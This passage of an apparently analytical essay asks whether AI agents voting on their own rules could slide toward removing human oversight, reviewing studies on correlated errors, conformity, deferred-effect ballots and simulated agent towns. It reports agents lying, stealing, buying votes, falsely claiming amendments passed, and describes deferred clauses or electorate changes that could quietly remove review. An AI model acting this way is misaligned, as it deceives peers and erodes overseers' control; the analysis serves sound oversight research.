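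A rulebook of a few thousand words is far shorter than any of these inputs. Voters would have difficulty when they also received old debates, activity logs and a hundred rival proposals. An agent might then understand an amendment that exempts low-scoring actions from review, but fail to connect it with an earlier one that lets agents set the scores.

### Shared judgement

A vote among many people can correct individual mistakes because people tend to make different ones. Suppose each of ten agents has a 0.3 chance of wrongly approving a harmful amendment, which needs seven votes to pass. If their errors are independent, the probability that it passes is

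$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k}\approx 0.011,$$

or about 1 per cent. If all ten always vote alike, they are in effect one voter, and the amendment passes 30 per cent of the time. If they share one judgement on half of all proposals and decide independently on the rest, the figure is about 16 per cent.

Agents that all vote the same way are more likely than independent voters to pass a bad amendment, unless errors are very common. If each agent had a 0.5 chance of wrongly approving the amendment, independent voters would pass it 17 per cent of the time, and identical voters 50 per cent. Independent voters become more likely to pass it only when each agent's chance of error is above about 0.73. At 0.8, independent voters would pass it 88 per cent of the time, and identical voters 80 per cent.

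The gap between independent and identical voters is larger for a series of amendments than for a single one. Independent voters with a 30 per cent error rate would almost never pass five harmful amendments in a row. Identical voters with one blind spot covering all five would pass the whole series 30 per cent of the time. This would be accumulation rather than a slippery slope, because the earlier amendments would not cause the later ones to pass.

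Copies of a single model are not quite identical voters, since their output is partly random and they may have different notes. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), stored details about a user changed the reasoning of four models on questions where the details were irrelevant. Differences in memory may therefore make copies disagree without good reason.

Using models from different companies as voters reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company were more likely to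 agree when wrong, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others outvoted it too often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in an exploratory comparison of models from two companies that models can also be confident in shared mistakes, though it had only a few to examine.

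On a yes-or-no ballot, two voters that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same proposal. The Colombian result is therefore more useful here than the 60 per cent figure. However, the questions behind these results all had correct answers, whereas agents voting on human oversight may disagree about values as well as facts.

Some slippery slopes should be weaker among AI agents that share the same judgement. In the earlier ten-agent assembly, the group went from requiring human approval to relying on a risk scorer alone because its cautious, thrifty and pro-automation agents formed a different majority at each step. Ten agents with the same fixed ranking can't be led step by step to a rule they would have rejected at the start, because if they prefer A to the current rule and B to A, they also prefer B to the current rule. Agents with different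 jobs or instructions could still form rival groups, and money already spent could change even a uniform group's ranking.

But shared judgement makes other slippery-slope mechanisms more dangerous. In a group of ten people, four who remember the original rule can block an amendment that needs seven votes. If ten AI agents all compare proposals only with the current rule, none of them will vote against an amendment because it strays too far from the original.

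### Conformity and committed minorities

Agents may also vote alike because they follow one another. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 models questions with one correct answer after showing them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of trials, compared with about 32 per cent for people in a classic experiment of this kind. Telling the models to reason before answering reduced the rate to 6.7 per cent. Without that instruction, the rate was 17.4 per cent when the other participants were labelled as AI assistants.

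The models conformed less than people, but a dissenter also did less to reduce their conformity. When one other participant gives the right answer, human conformity falls from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. Among the models, a correct dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter to another, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. An agent that votes alone to keep a safeguard may therefore encourage few others to do so. Arguing might achieve more, since the debates run by Geng and colleagues changed many stated positions.

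*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) represents the pull of a majority by a number β. Let *m* be the average opinion in a group, from −1 if everyone opposes an option to +1 if everyone supports it. The probability that an agent supports it is

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right].$$

If seven agents out of ten are in favour, *m* is 0.4. An agent then supports the option 83 per cent of the time if β is 2, so the majority tends to grow, but only 60 per cent of the time if β is 0.5, so the majority tends to shrink. A lasting consensus requires β above 1, and for most models β falls as the group grows. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this decline to the difficulty of spotting a narrow majority in a long list of opinions. The model it tested followed a three-to-one majority every time, whatever the group's size. Printing a running total on the ballot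 might therefore make a narrow majority more influential.

As *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) emphasises, conformity produces a cascade only if later voters see earlier votes. When they do, a researcher may be able to predict the outcome from a single agent's behaviour. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to share a post after seeing how many of its contacts had done so, and used this to predict how far posts would spread through whole networks. Following others can also be useful. In the tasks studied in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups tended to do better when agents switched to a majority answer that was better than their own, although one switch to a worse answer could cancel the gain.

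Volokh's momentum slope depends on an early victory changing what other people think can win. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in groups of eight agents that could collude. Colluders gained if enough agents joined them and lost if too few did, and every agent saw the results. When collusion needed four agents, training against it reduced the initial rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 or 35.7 per cent, depending on the method, but the rate rose again as the agents saw collusion succeed. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early failures discouraged it. However, these agents profited from joining the winning side, whereas an agent voting on an amendment usually loses nothing by backing the losing side.

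A small group that never changes its mind can also change what a larger group chooses. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Groups of 24 soon agreed on one letter. The researchers then introduced agents that always chose a different letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these committed agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to convert the rest. Similar experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25 per cent. The models are now old, and the agents had no reason to care which letter won.

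A committed minority of 2 per cent can't pass an amendment that needs 70 per cent of the vote. It could have more influence after the vote, when agents settle in practice what counts as a "routine" payment. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that intermediate conventions can open or close routes from one convention to another. This resembles a slippery slope, in which a first step makes a later one easier, though the finding concerns habits rather than votes.

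### A changing electorate

In Volokh's example of a political-power slope, the share of gun owners takes years to fall from 50 to 40 per cent. An agent assembly could change its membership in minutes. If six agents out of ten support an amendment that needs 70 per cent, they are one vote short. Deleting two of their opponents would leave them with six votes out of eight, or 75 per cent, without changing anyone's opinion.

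Some agents can already recruit others. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), teams of agents are allowed to edit their own constitution and add new members. Their instructions recommend adding an agent as a more durable improvement than adding a paragraph to the constitution, and require the new agent to use the same model as its teammates. If these recruits could vote, their votes would add little independent judgement.

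It may also be hard to tell how many separate voters there are. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that people can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person.

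A high threshold offers some protection against fake voters. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules that use supermajorities to stop them from changing the current rule against the wishes of genuine voters. But a company can also change the electorate by accident. If it upgrades the model that all its agents use, it replaces every voter at once, and the new voters may have no record of the debate over the first step.

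### Human motives that agents may lack

Agents don't run for re-election or depend on donors, and they don't have a public reputation to protect unless someone designs the system that way. Training might create similar pressures, though. Soffer and colleagues found that models discounted a wrong majority from another group, except when that group was human. They suggest this exception may come from training models to defer to people. It is unknown whether models also avoid opposing small changes for fear of looking petty or extreme.

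A bias towards inaction could make agents less willing to loosen rules. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites earlier work in which models showed a stronger omission bias than people (judging harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act), but notes that this work used only 13 pairs of stories and few families of models. If the bias extends to amendments, agents might hesitate both to remove a safeguard and to restore it afterwards. An amendment's wording could also reverse the effect, for example by describing letting a payment through as simply not blocking it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* finds that the form of a ballot can change how agents vote.

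### Predictions

The table compares an assembly of AI agents with a human one. Its entries are predictions, not findings. Most of the agents are assumed to run on the same model.

| Mechanism | Prediction among agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering slope caused by rival groups of voters | Weaker | Copies of one model tend to rank the options alike |
| Cost-lowering slope caused by money spent, new tools or new records | Unknown | Agents face the same changed costs as people but may weigh them differently |
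| Enforcement, equality and administration slopes | Unknown | They depend on how much agents dislike evasion, unequal treatment and awkward rules |
| Is-ought heuristic | Stronger | Existing rules are in the prompt, and copies may all defer to them |
| Extremeness aversion | Unknown | It depends on whether agents favour middle options and which options they see |
| Giving A credit it didn't earn | Stronger | Agents may write the reports they rely on, and copies can share a misreading |
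| Growing used to change | Weaker without memory, unknown with it | Notes and retraining can carry earlier changes forward |
| Small-change tolerance from lack of time | Weaker | Reading is cheap, unless proposals become too numerous |
| Small-change tolerance from a moving baseline | Stronger | Agents may see only the current rule, though a record of the original would help |
| Small-change tolerance from fear of looking extreme | Unknown | Training may or may not produce a similar reluctance |
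| Drift in the meaning of a vague rule | Unknown | The minority needed to change a convention varies enormously |
| Political-power slope | Stronger | Copying, deleting or upgrading agents can change the electorate quickly |
| Momentum | Unknown | Agents copied successful colluders, but most votes offer no reward for joining the winners |
| Accumulation through shared errors, without a slope | Stronger | The same blind spot can affect every voter on every ballot |

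## Controlled ballots put to AI voters

A researcher can test some of these predictions by keeping a proposal fixed, changing one feature of the vote, and counting how many models change their answer. Gregory Rehm does this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, in a simulated fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern. The laws in his experiments removed agents from the fishery, but none removed human oversight, and Rehm lists constitutional amendment among the variations that could change his results. Still, the agents voted on binding rules with serious consequences, and small changes to the ballot had large effects.

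### A fishery with laws

Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish a round to survive and can save any surplus. The fish left in the lake double after every round, up to the lake's capacity. If the capacity stays at 100, the agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, well above the 35 they need. In a harder version the capacity shrinks to 65, which is just enough if the agents save early on. In the harshest version it shrinks to 56, so the lake yields only 28 units a round and can't feed all five.

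After each catch the agents talk, and each may propose a law that changes catch limits, penalties, savings, a shared treasury or the group's membership. Software tests each law on a copy of the current state. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a ballot preview, which lists what the law would change immediately. If a majority approves, the law runs every round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight models. When fish were plentiful, making laws raised the share of groups that finished without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though this difference lost statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the harshest version, groups with laws avoided starvation in one of 40 runs, and groups without laws in none.

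The agents saw that removing one member could save the rest, since four can live on 28 units a round. They often proposed laws to remove members but nearly always voted them down. Across the three versions, laws whose preview named a victim made up 17 per cent of proposals and passed 1.6 per cent of the time, while catch limits passed 35 per cent of the time. When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote, 15 per cent of groups got through the harshest version without starvation. The figure was 27.5 per cent both when he let the agents reason at length and when he gave them a treasury of 100 units at the start. The successful groups that reasoned at length removed members, while nearly all the successful groups with a treasury shared it out and kept all five.

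Some removal laws passed more easily because their effect was deferred until a later condition was met, such as a fall in the fish stock. The software tested every law against the current state, so the preview of a deferred law mentioned no removal. In the harshest version, these laws passed 34 per cent of the time when agents voted, compared with 6 per cent for laws whose preview named a victim. Groups adopted 66 deferred laws across all the runs, and in 24 cases the group later removed a member. Because the two kinds of law might also have differed in other ways, Rehm ran a controlled test.

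### The same law, now or later

Rehm edited one law from the records. When the fish stock falls to a set level, the law limits catches and removes any agent that can't get enough to live. If the level is just above the current stock, the law removes an agent at once and the preview names that agent. If the level is 10, which is below the current stock, nothing happens yet and the preview lists no effects. Rehm also wrote matching versions that help the same agent by raising its catch limit. The eight models cast 2,400 ballots on these laws, of which 2,382 were usable.

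| What the law does to the agent | Ballots in favour, immediate effect | Ballots in favour, deferred effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Helps it | 60.1% | 63.0% |

A law with an immediate effect got about 52 points less support when it removed the agent than when it helped the agent. When the effect was deferred, the difference was only 8 points. In the version where the lake couldn't feed everyone, the law that deferred removal got slightly more support than the harmless law.

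Most voters understood what they were approving. Two thirds of those who read the summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their own words when they explained their vote, as did 80 per cent of those who saw the full source code instead. Showing the code reduced support for the deferred removal from 74 to 35 per cent and for the immediate one from 12 to 4 per cent, so the deferred version remained far more popular. Support for the helpful laws also fell by nearly half, which suggests that reading code made the models less likely to approve any proposal.

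Part of the preference for deferred removal may be sensible, since a removal that might never happen does less harm than one that happens today. Comparing different ballots on the same law is therefore a better test of the ballot's influence. When Rehm added a true sentence saying which agent the deferred law would remove if the stock fell to 10, support dropped from 54.7 to 32.6 per cent, although the voters could already have worked this out from the catch figures they had.

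A follow-up with 1,913 usable ballots tested the effects of delay and naming separately. An immediate removal won 9.3 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent, and 15 per cent when voters read only that one agent would go. A deferred removal won 33 per cent with the agent named and 55 per cent without. The delay made more difference than the name. The name mattered mostly when it was the voter's own. Naming the voter cut support for a deferred removal from 54 to 15 per cent, while naming another agent cut it only from 56 to 51 per cent.

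Models differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted against the immediate removal on all 60 ballots and for the deferred removal on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both nearly every time. Eight models are too few to predict how another would vote.

The same kind of clause could remove an oversight safeguard. Suppose an amendment lets agents approve one another's requests whenever more than 500 are waiting for a human. If the queue is short on the day of the vote, a preview that applies the amendment to current conditions will show no change. This part of the problem comes from the software and would occur with any voters. The experiment adds some evidence that AI voters might approve the clause even if they understood it.

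Self-protection limited removals most in the fishery, where agents mainly objected to deferred removals when they were the ones named. It would probably be absent from a vote on ending humans' say over the agents, because those humans may have no vote. If agents care about human reviewers roughly as much as they cared about other agents, naming the people affected would change few votes. They might care more, since developers train models to defer to people, but Rehm did not test this.

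A single vote adopts both a rule and its deferred effect, so a deferred effect isn't a slippery slope. It could still lead to one. After the queue clause passes, someone could propose lowering the limit from 500 waiting requests to 50. That would change one number in an existing rule, and it might look much smaller than a proposal to let agents approve one another's requests.

### Procedure, framing and pressure

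In another 5,760 ballots, Rehm used a simpler law that removes one named agent immediately, and added a short note to some prompts. Without a note, the models approved removing another agent half the time. A note saying that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by 10 points. A due-process note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposal had. This note lowered approval by 28 points, with a decrease in all eight models. These figures combine ballots with and without extended reasoning.

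The missing warning may have counted for more than the death because the due-process note changes what the rules permit. A voter that simply follows the rules should therefore reject the law every time, but 22.5 per cent of ballots still approved it. The result suggests that agents may respect written conditions for weakening a safeguard more than a description of the danger. The agents would have to be unable to amend those conditions, or they could remove them before weakening the safeguard.

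Extended reasoning widened the difference between ballots with and without the due-process note. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, reasoning raised approval of the law from 34 to 53 ballots out of 70 without the note, and lowered it from 30 to 18 with the note. The fall is too uncertain to count on its own, but the gap between the two changes is clear. Reasoning seems to have made models more willing to accept a harm they thought necessary, but not to ignore a procedure.

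Notes about motives had even larger effects. In the harshest conditions, the models voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time without a note, 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with a note about self-interest. The duty note also praised removal and promised a reward, so 91 per cent is probably near the upper limit of the effect framing can have. Whoever writes the voters' prompts could therefore decide a vote without changing the amendment. Under every note, the models reported a moral concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots, so stated concern is a poor guide to how an agent will vote.

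Rehm also ran a small pilot to test whether social pressure changes votes. On some ballots he discouraged criticism of the proposal, threatened the voter or offered a reward for silence. Across 672 ballots from four models, none of these clearly changed approval. This is weak evidence that AI voters lack the human fear of looking petty or extreme, which Volokh thinks helps small changes pass. Four models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

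### Do approvals lead to more approvals?

The fishery ballots don't test whether one decision affects the next. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They showed models three similar past cases, then asked them to decide a new refund or insurance request under a written policy. Each past case had facts and a recorded decision, and the researchers could change either while keeping the new request the same.

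In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, but allows discretion. An update had also removed a feature the shop advertised. When three near-copies of the request were marked as denied, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash denied the refund all six times. When the same three cases were marked as approved, it approved the refund all six times and cited them as a reason.

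The main experiment used 65 requests that DeepSeek found hard to decide. DeepSeek approved 55.1 per cent of them when it saw no past cases. The table shows its approval rate when it saw past cases that, in the judgement of the person who wrote them, the policy's rules either favoured or opposed.

| Recorded decision in the past cases | Past cases that should be approved | Past cases that should be denied |
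|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Recorded approvals raised the approval rate by 41.7 points on average compared with recorded denials. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar effect of 32.7 points. One would expect this if models use the is-ought heuristic, treating an existing decision as evidence of what is right.

Without recorded decisions, the facts of the earlier cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower after it saw cases that deserved approval than after it saw cases that deserved denial. One possible reason is that a borderline request looks weak beside strong ones. The effect was about equally large for requests that human judges would have approved and requests they would have denied, so it did not only correct excessive leniency.

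These two effects partly cancel out when the past decisions are correct. When the past cases deserved approval and were recorded as approved, DeepSeek approved 44.1 per cent of new requests, fewer than it approved with no past cases. The rate rose to 73.6 per cent only when the record contained approvals that the policy didn't justify. Correct approvals therefore don't seem to start a slide, but lenient ones might, because each makes the next lenient decision more likely.

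An exemption for "routine" payments could widen in this way. If agents wrongly approve a few doubtful payments and then consult the record, similar payments will look acceptable. Somewhat similarly, the students who judged Finnish land accepted a doubtful area more readily after learning that a nearby case had qualified. No one in either experiment voted to change the rule.

The effect of recorded approvals depended heavily on similarity. When Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with cases based on a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points, and its margin of error reached zero. If amendments work the same way, an earlier cut in the number of reviews would do more to win support for a second cut than an earlier amendment about risk scores would. In Volokh's account, though, one measure can also lead to a quite different one, as when a gun register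 makes confiscation easier. An experiment on the influence of similar cases would not detect such effects.

The effect of the record also shrinks when a model reasons before answering. In a test with invented organisations, the effect fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But reasoning also made DeepSeek stricter in general, which may account for part of the fall.

In another version, DeepSeek itself decided three easy cases before the hard one, all in the same conversation. It approved the hard request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the margin of error ran from a 27-point fall to a 5-point rise. There was no sign that a run of approvals made another approval more likely.

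### Earlier verdicts, scores and requests

A longer run of decisions might have more influence. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, showed 12 models between 5 and 50 earlier verdicts, nine tenths of them "yes" or nine tenths "no", then asked them to judge a new piece of code, forum comment or meal. In 15.3 per cent of comparisons, a model's most common answer differed from the one it gave without a history, though some of those differences were probably due to chance.

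The direction of the change is unclear. According to the paper's text, a history of verdicts moved answers about five points towards "no" on average. But its formula gives a positive score when a model follows the earlier verdicts, and the average score after a run of "no" was negative, which would mean fewer "no" answers. A follow-up on two models found that both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. Temkit therefore doesn't show whether earlier approvals make later ones more likely. The finding on run length is less affected by this problem. Fifty earlier verdicts changed answers about as much as five did. If votes on amendments behave similarly, most of any effect would appear within the first few votes.

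An earlier judgement of the same item influences models more clearly. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to give 20 texts a score out of five. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier failing score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The share of texts that passed fell by 14 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and 22 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

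They also gave GPT-4.1 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6 per cent of the labels when it couldn't see them, and 11.3 per cent when the prompt included them. For 219 other messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent. Adding a warning to ignore earlier judgements prevented this drop, but didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored texts.

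Voters who see an amendment's earlier defeats might be influenced by them and become less favourable each time supporters reword it and propose it again. Supporters would then have a reason to present each version as new. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing scores, so their results don't show that an earlier success makes a second approval more likely.

The order of proposals may matter too, for instance if someone proposes abolishing human review only to make sampling look moderate. The closest evidence concerns users' requests to models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reports that refusing a large request made some models more willing to grant a smaller one and others less willing, depending mostly on the model family. Even a harmless earlier exchange lowered compliance in all nine models. A tactic that works on an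 assembly running one company's model could therefore backfire with another's.

Other researchers have found that models sometimes give in to gradually escalating requests. But a model that grants a user's request is not voting on a rule, and it has no earlier amendment to treat as evidence.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments puts the same amendment to voters both with and without an earlier, smaller one already in force. That comparison would be inexpensive to run. Suppose the original rule requires humans to review 1,000 actions a day, the first step (A) lowers this to 600, and the later step (B) lowers it to 360. Fresh copies of a model would each vote on an identically worded B under one of six conditions.

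| Reviews now required | What voters learn about earlier votes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nothing | Measures support for B without A |
| 600 | Agents adopted this rule last month | Measures support for B after A |
| 600 | Nothing | Removes the knowledge that agents voted for A |
| 600 | Agents adopted this rule last month, and it replaced a rule of 1,000 | Restores the original baseline |
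| 1,000 | Agents rejected a cut to 600 | Tests whether merely considering A matters |
| 1,000 | Agents adopted an unrelated amendment | Tests whether any earlier vote matters |

The difference between the top two conditions measures the slope. In theory, adopting A can't raise support for B among agents with fixed, single-peaked preferences. It may lower support, because an agent whose favourite number is 600 will now be satisfied. A clear rise in support would therefore be hard to explain without a slippery-slope mechanism.

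The other conditions help show why support rises. If it rises even when voters don't know that anyone voted for the 600 rule, they may be tolerating a smaller change or trusting whatever rule is in force. If it rises only when they know about the vote, they are probably treating other agents' approval as evidence. If it falls again when they see the original figure, their baseline had moved.

Testing a cost-lowering slope requires a different pair of amendments. Amendment A could add an automated risk scorer alongside human review, and amendment B could then remove the human review. The researcher would vary whether the company had already paid for the scorer, whether it was charged for each use, and whether there was a record of how often the scorer agreed with the human reviewers. An agent that preferred human review at first but switched once the scorer was free would be like Volokh's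 voters who oppose police cameras until the town has bought them.

A high approval threshold can magnify the effect. Suppose ten agents vote independently and B needs seven votes. If each agent has a 55 per cent chance of supporting B, B passes about 27 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 65 per cent after A, B passes about 51 per cent of the time. If the ten agents always vote alike, B's chance of passing rises only from 55 to 65 per cent.

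Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 390 independent ballots in each condition. The experiment would need many different amendments and several models, because one model might keep giving the same answer to the same question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time Rehm repeated a ballot on the simpler removal law. The experiment should also include amendments that models usually accept or reject, since Yao and colleagues chose close calls for their main test and found much weaker effects among other requests.

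Models might refuse to weaken human oversight under any conditions, which would leave no slope to measure. That would be reassuring unless they voted that way because they recognised a test. Running the same series on an ordinary rule, such as a spending limit, would show whether they treat oversight differently from other rules.

Software for such votes already exists. In *Internal vs. External*, agents add, change or repeal rules by simple majority, without debate, and give a reason for each vote. A researcher could add A to some groups' rulebooks, have every group vote on B, and check whether the voters' reasons mention A. If B gained more support in the groups with A, some groups could next vote on each cut in the series from 1,000 reviews to 78, while others voted on the same total cut at once.

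## Simulated societies in which agents amend their own rules

In most controlled ballots, a researcher writes the proposal and the experiment ends with the vote. If agents instead draft their own amendments and live under them for days, they can react to rules they have already passed, and one amendment can lead to another. The company Emergence AI set up this kind of test in *Emergence World*.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

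The company ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four towns, a single model controlled all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed all four models. The agents had the same ten jobs in every town, such as conflict mediator and resource strategist. They kept memories and diaries, and spent credits to recharge their energy. An agent that ran out of energy died.

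At the town hall, agents could propose adding articles to a shared constitution, adding tools, or admitting or removing members. Under the constitution's first article, the document is not final and proposals need 70 per cent support to pass. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a group of ten, six others have to agree.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Share of votes in favour | Articles added |
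|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | Between 55 and 85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | Near 55% | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | High, on a few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes cast | 0 |

The Grok agents fought and stole, and all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on any, and they failed to keep themselves alive for more than about a week. The company's post about *Emergence World* gives slightly different approval rates from the paper, with both the Grok town and the mixed town between 55 and 85 per cent.

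These figures come from one run of each town. The developers say they ran each version several times and got the same broad outcome, although the numbers varied. They also chose cheaper models over each company's best. A second season was under way by July 2026, according to Journal du Net's interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). The README for *Emergence World* lists stronger models for that season, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

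The Gemini agents disagreed with one another far more often than the Claude agents did, so copies of one model don't always vote alike. The mixed town had the most votes and apparently the most disagreement. Mixing models might produce more dissent, but arson, theft and the deaths of seven agents gave this town's agents other reasons to disagree.

An agent's companions can also change how it behaves. Kade, an agent running on Claude, broke no rules in the Claude town, but in the mixed town it threatened and twice stole from an agent that had burned down its home. If companions affect votes in the same way, testing how a model votes among its own copies may not reliably predict how it votes in a mixed group.

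### What 98 per cent approval means

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, about 325 of them (98 per cent) in favour. The developers consider an approval rate of 55 to 85 per cent healthy, and call a higher rate rubber-stamping and a lower one gridlock. However, they add that the large number of votes suggests the agents were genuinely taking part.

The 98 per cent figure leaves out agents that didn't vote. Because a proposal needs support from 70 per cent of all agents, not voting has the same effect as voting against it. Nine agents besides the proposer could vote on each proposal, and on average fewer than six did. Some of those that didn't vote may have been opponents, and others may have arrived after the proposal had passed, since it passes as soon as six agents besides the proposer support it.

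The prompts encourage agents to make proposals. An agent can restore its "influence" by, among other things, getting a proposal accepted. The job description for the agent Flora also calls for taxes and penalties on inactivity. On the first day, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, which passed with six votes. An amendment that looks like the agents' own idea may therefore have come from whoever wrote the prompts.

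Other instructions encourage caution. Every prompt tells agents to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything, and the agent Lovely has the job of asking whether a change should happen at all. The Claude agents cast only about seven votes against proposals in 15 days, so these instructions can't have produced much open opposition among them.

However, a high approval rate doesn't show that there was a slippery slope, since support in the Claude town was high from the beginning. By the second day, the agents had ratified every proposal submitted. If each of the nine other agents voted for any proposal with probability 0.98, independently of the other agents and of earlier votes, a proposal would get the six votes it needs more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Passing one amendment could hardly improve the next one's chances.

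If agents approved changes to human oversight this readily, the five amendments that cut daily reviews from 1,000 to 78 could all pass by accumulation alone. It is unclear whether Claude agents would do so, because most of the articles the paper describes put new duties on agents.

An average approval rate in the healthy range can also hide a steady rise in support. Suppose support for five successive cuts to human review rises from 70 to 90 per cent, five points at a time. The average is 80 per cent, which the developers would consider healthy. Someone who saw only that figure would not notice the rise or investigate whether the earlier cuts had caused it.

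If there were enough voting records, a researcher could look for a slippery slope by comparing what happened after proposals that only just passed with what happened after proposals that fell one vote short. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so if later, related proposals did better after a narrow success, the success itself probably helped. The mixed town would suit this test better than the Claude town, where few proposals can have met serious opposition.

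### Amendments that build on earlier ones

The clearest chain of linked proposals comes from the mixed town after most of its agents had died. The survivors proposed to create an agent called Lux, which they described as the "Seventh Node". The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still adopted a protocol for welcoming it, drew up an act to restore the town's founding history, and published a welcome letter. The only new tool the town ever registered also bore Lux's name.

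The first proposal made the later ones more likely, in the sense that the town had no need to welcome a new agent until someone proposed one. But there is no sign that anyone objected to the welcome protocol, so this doesn't look like a slippery slope. Opinion on recruitment does seem to have changed, since the town had rejected or abandoned earlier plans to recruit agents. The deaths of most of the population are a more obvious reason for that change than any earlier amendment.

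Deaths also change the electorate. If the threshold counts only living agents, three survivors can pass any amendment they all agree on. Agents can also vote to remove members, and the company's post describes an agent, Mira, that cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Such changes could start the kind of political-power slope that Volokh describes, although the developers don't report what the remaining agents did with their greater share of the vote.

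Some agents made false claims about which rules were in force. In the mixed town, Flora announced that "Article 15" was active, although the town had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal failed, an agent that had voted on it claimed it had passed. If voters treat existing rules as evidence of what is right, a false report that an amendment has passed could influence them as much as a true one. The official record was also unreliable, and wrongly listed the creation of Lux as complete. A rulebook could similarly list a human-review requirement long after the software had stopped applying it.

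An amendment can also change behaviour in ways its supporters didn't intend. On the first day, the Claude agents adopted a rule that public research claims must be testable. Some agents later deliberately spread false claims to test how others would respond. The developers say the town's articles on falsifiability rewarded this. The Claude agents committed no violence, theft or arson, but the developers confirmed another 18 messages in which agents lied that they had no credits, the highest number in any town.

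A classifier for violations flagged no actions in the Claude town during the first nine days, then 29 in the rest of the run. These came from only about six episodes, so the timing could be partly chance. But a trial that ended after a week would have shown a growing constitution and no recorded dishonesty.

Agents proposed vote trades more often than they completed them. In the Grok town alone, they made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the developers could confirm only two vote deals across all five towns. In one, two agents voted for each other's proposals. In the other, an agent accepted credits for its vote but later returned them. Vote trading could help a minority weaken a safeguard that others care little about.

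### What the towns show about human operators

None of the five articles in the original constitution mentions humans. The agents therefore had no oversight safeguard to vote away, and their readiness to pass other amendments is only indirect evidence of how they would treat one. The new articles that the paper names cover subjects such as inactivity, wagers and the testing of claims, but they are a small part of the 32. Checking whether the others affect human operators would require the town's records, but the project's README lists the data on every action the agents took as "coming soon".

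The towns did not require a human to approve what the agents passed. An AI agent called the town hall administrator checked each proposal for clarity and duplication and carried out those that got enough votes, which could mean amending the constitution, removing an agent or changing important settings of the simulation. A second AI agent reviewed the code for new tools. The developers could presumably still stop the whole simulation, but the rulebook gave them no part in approving individual changes.

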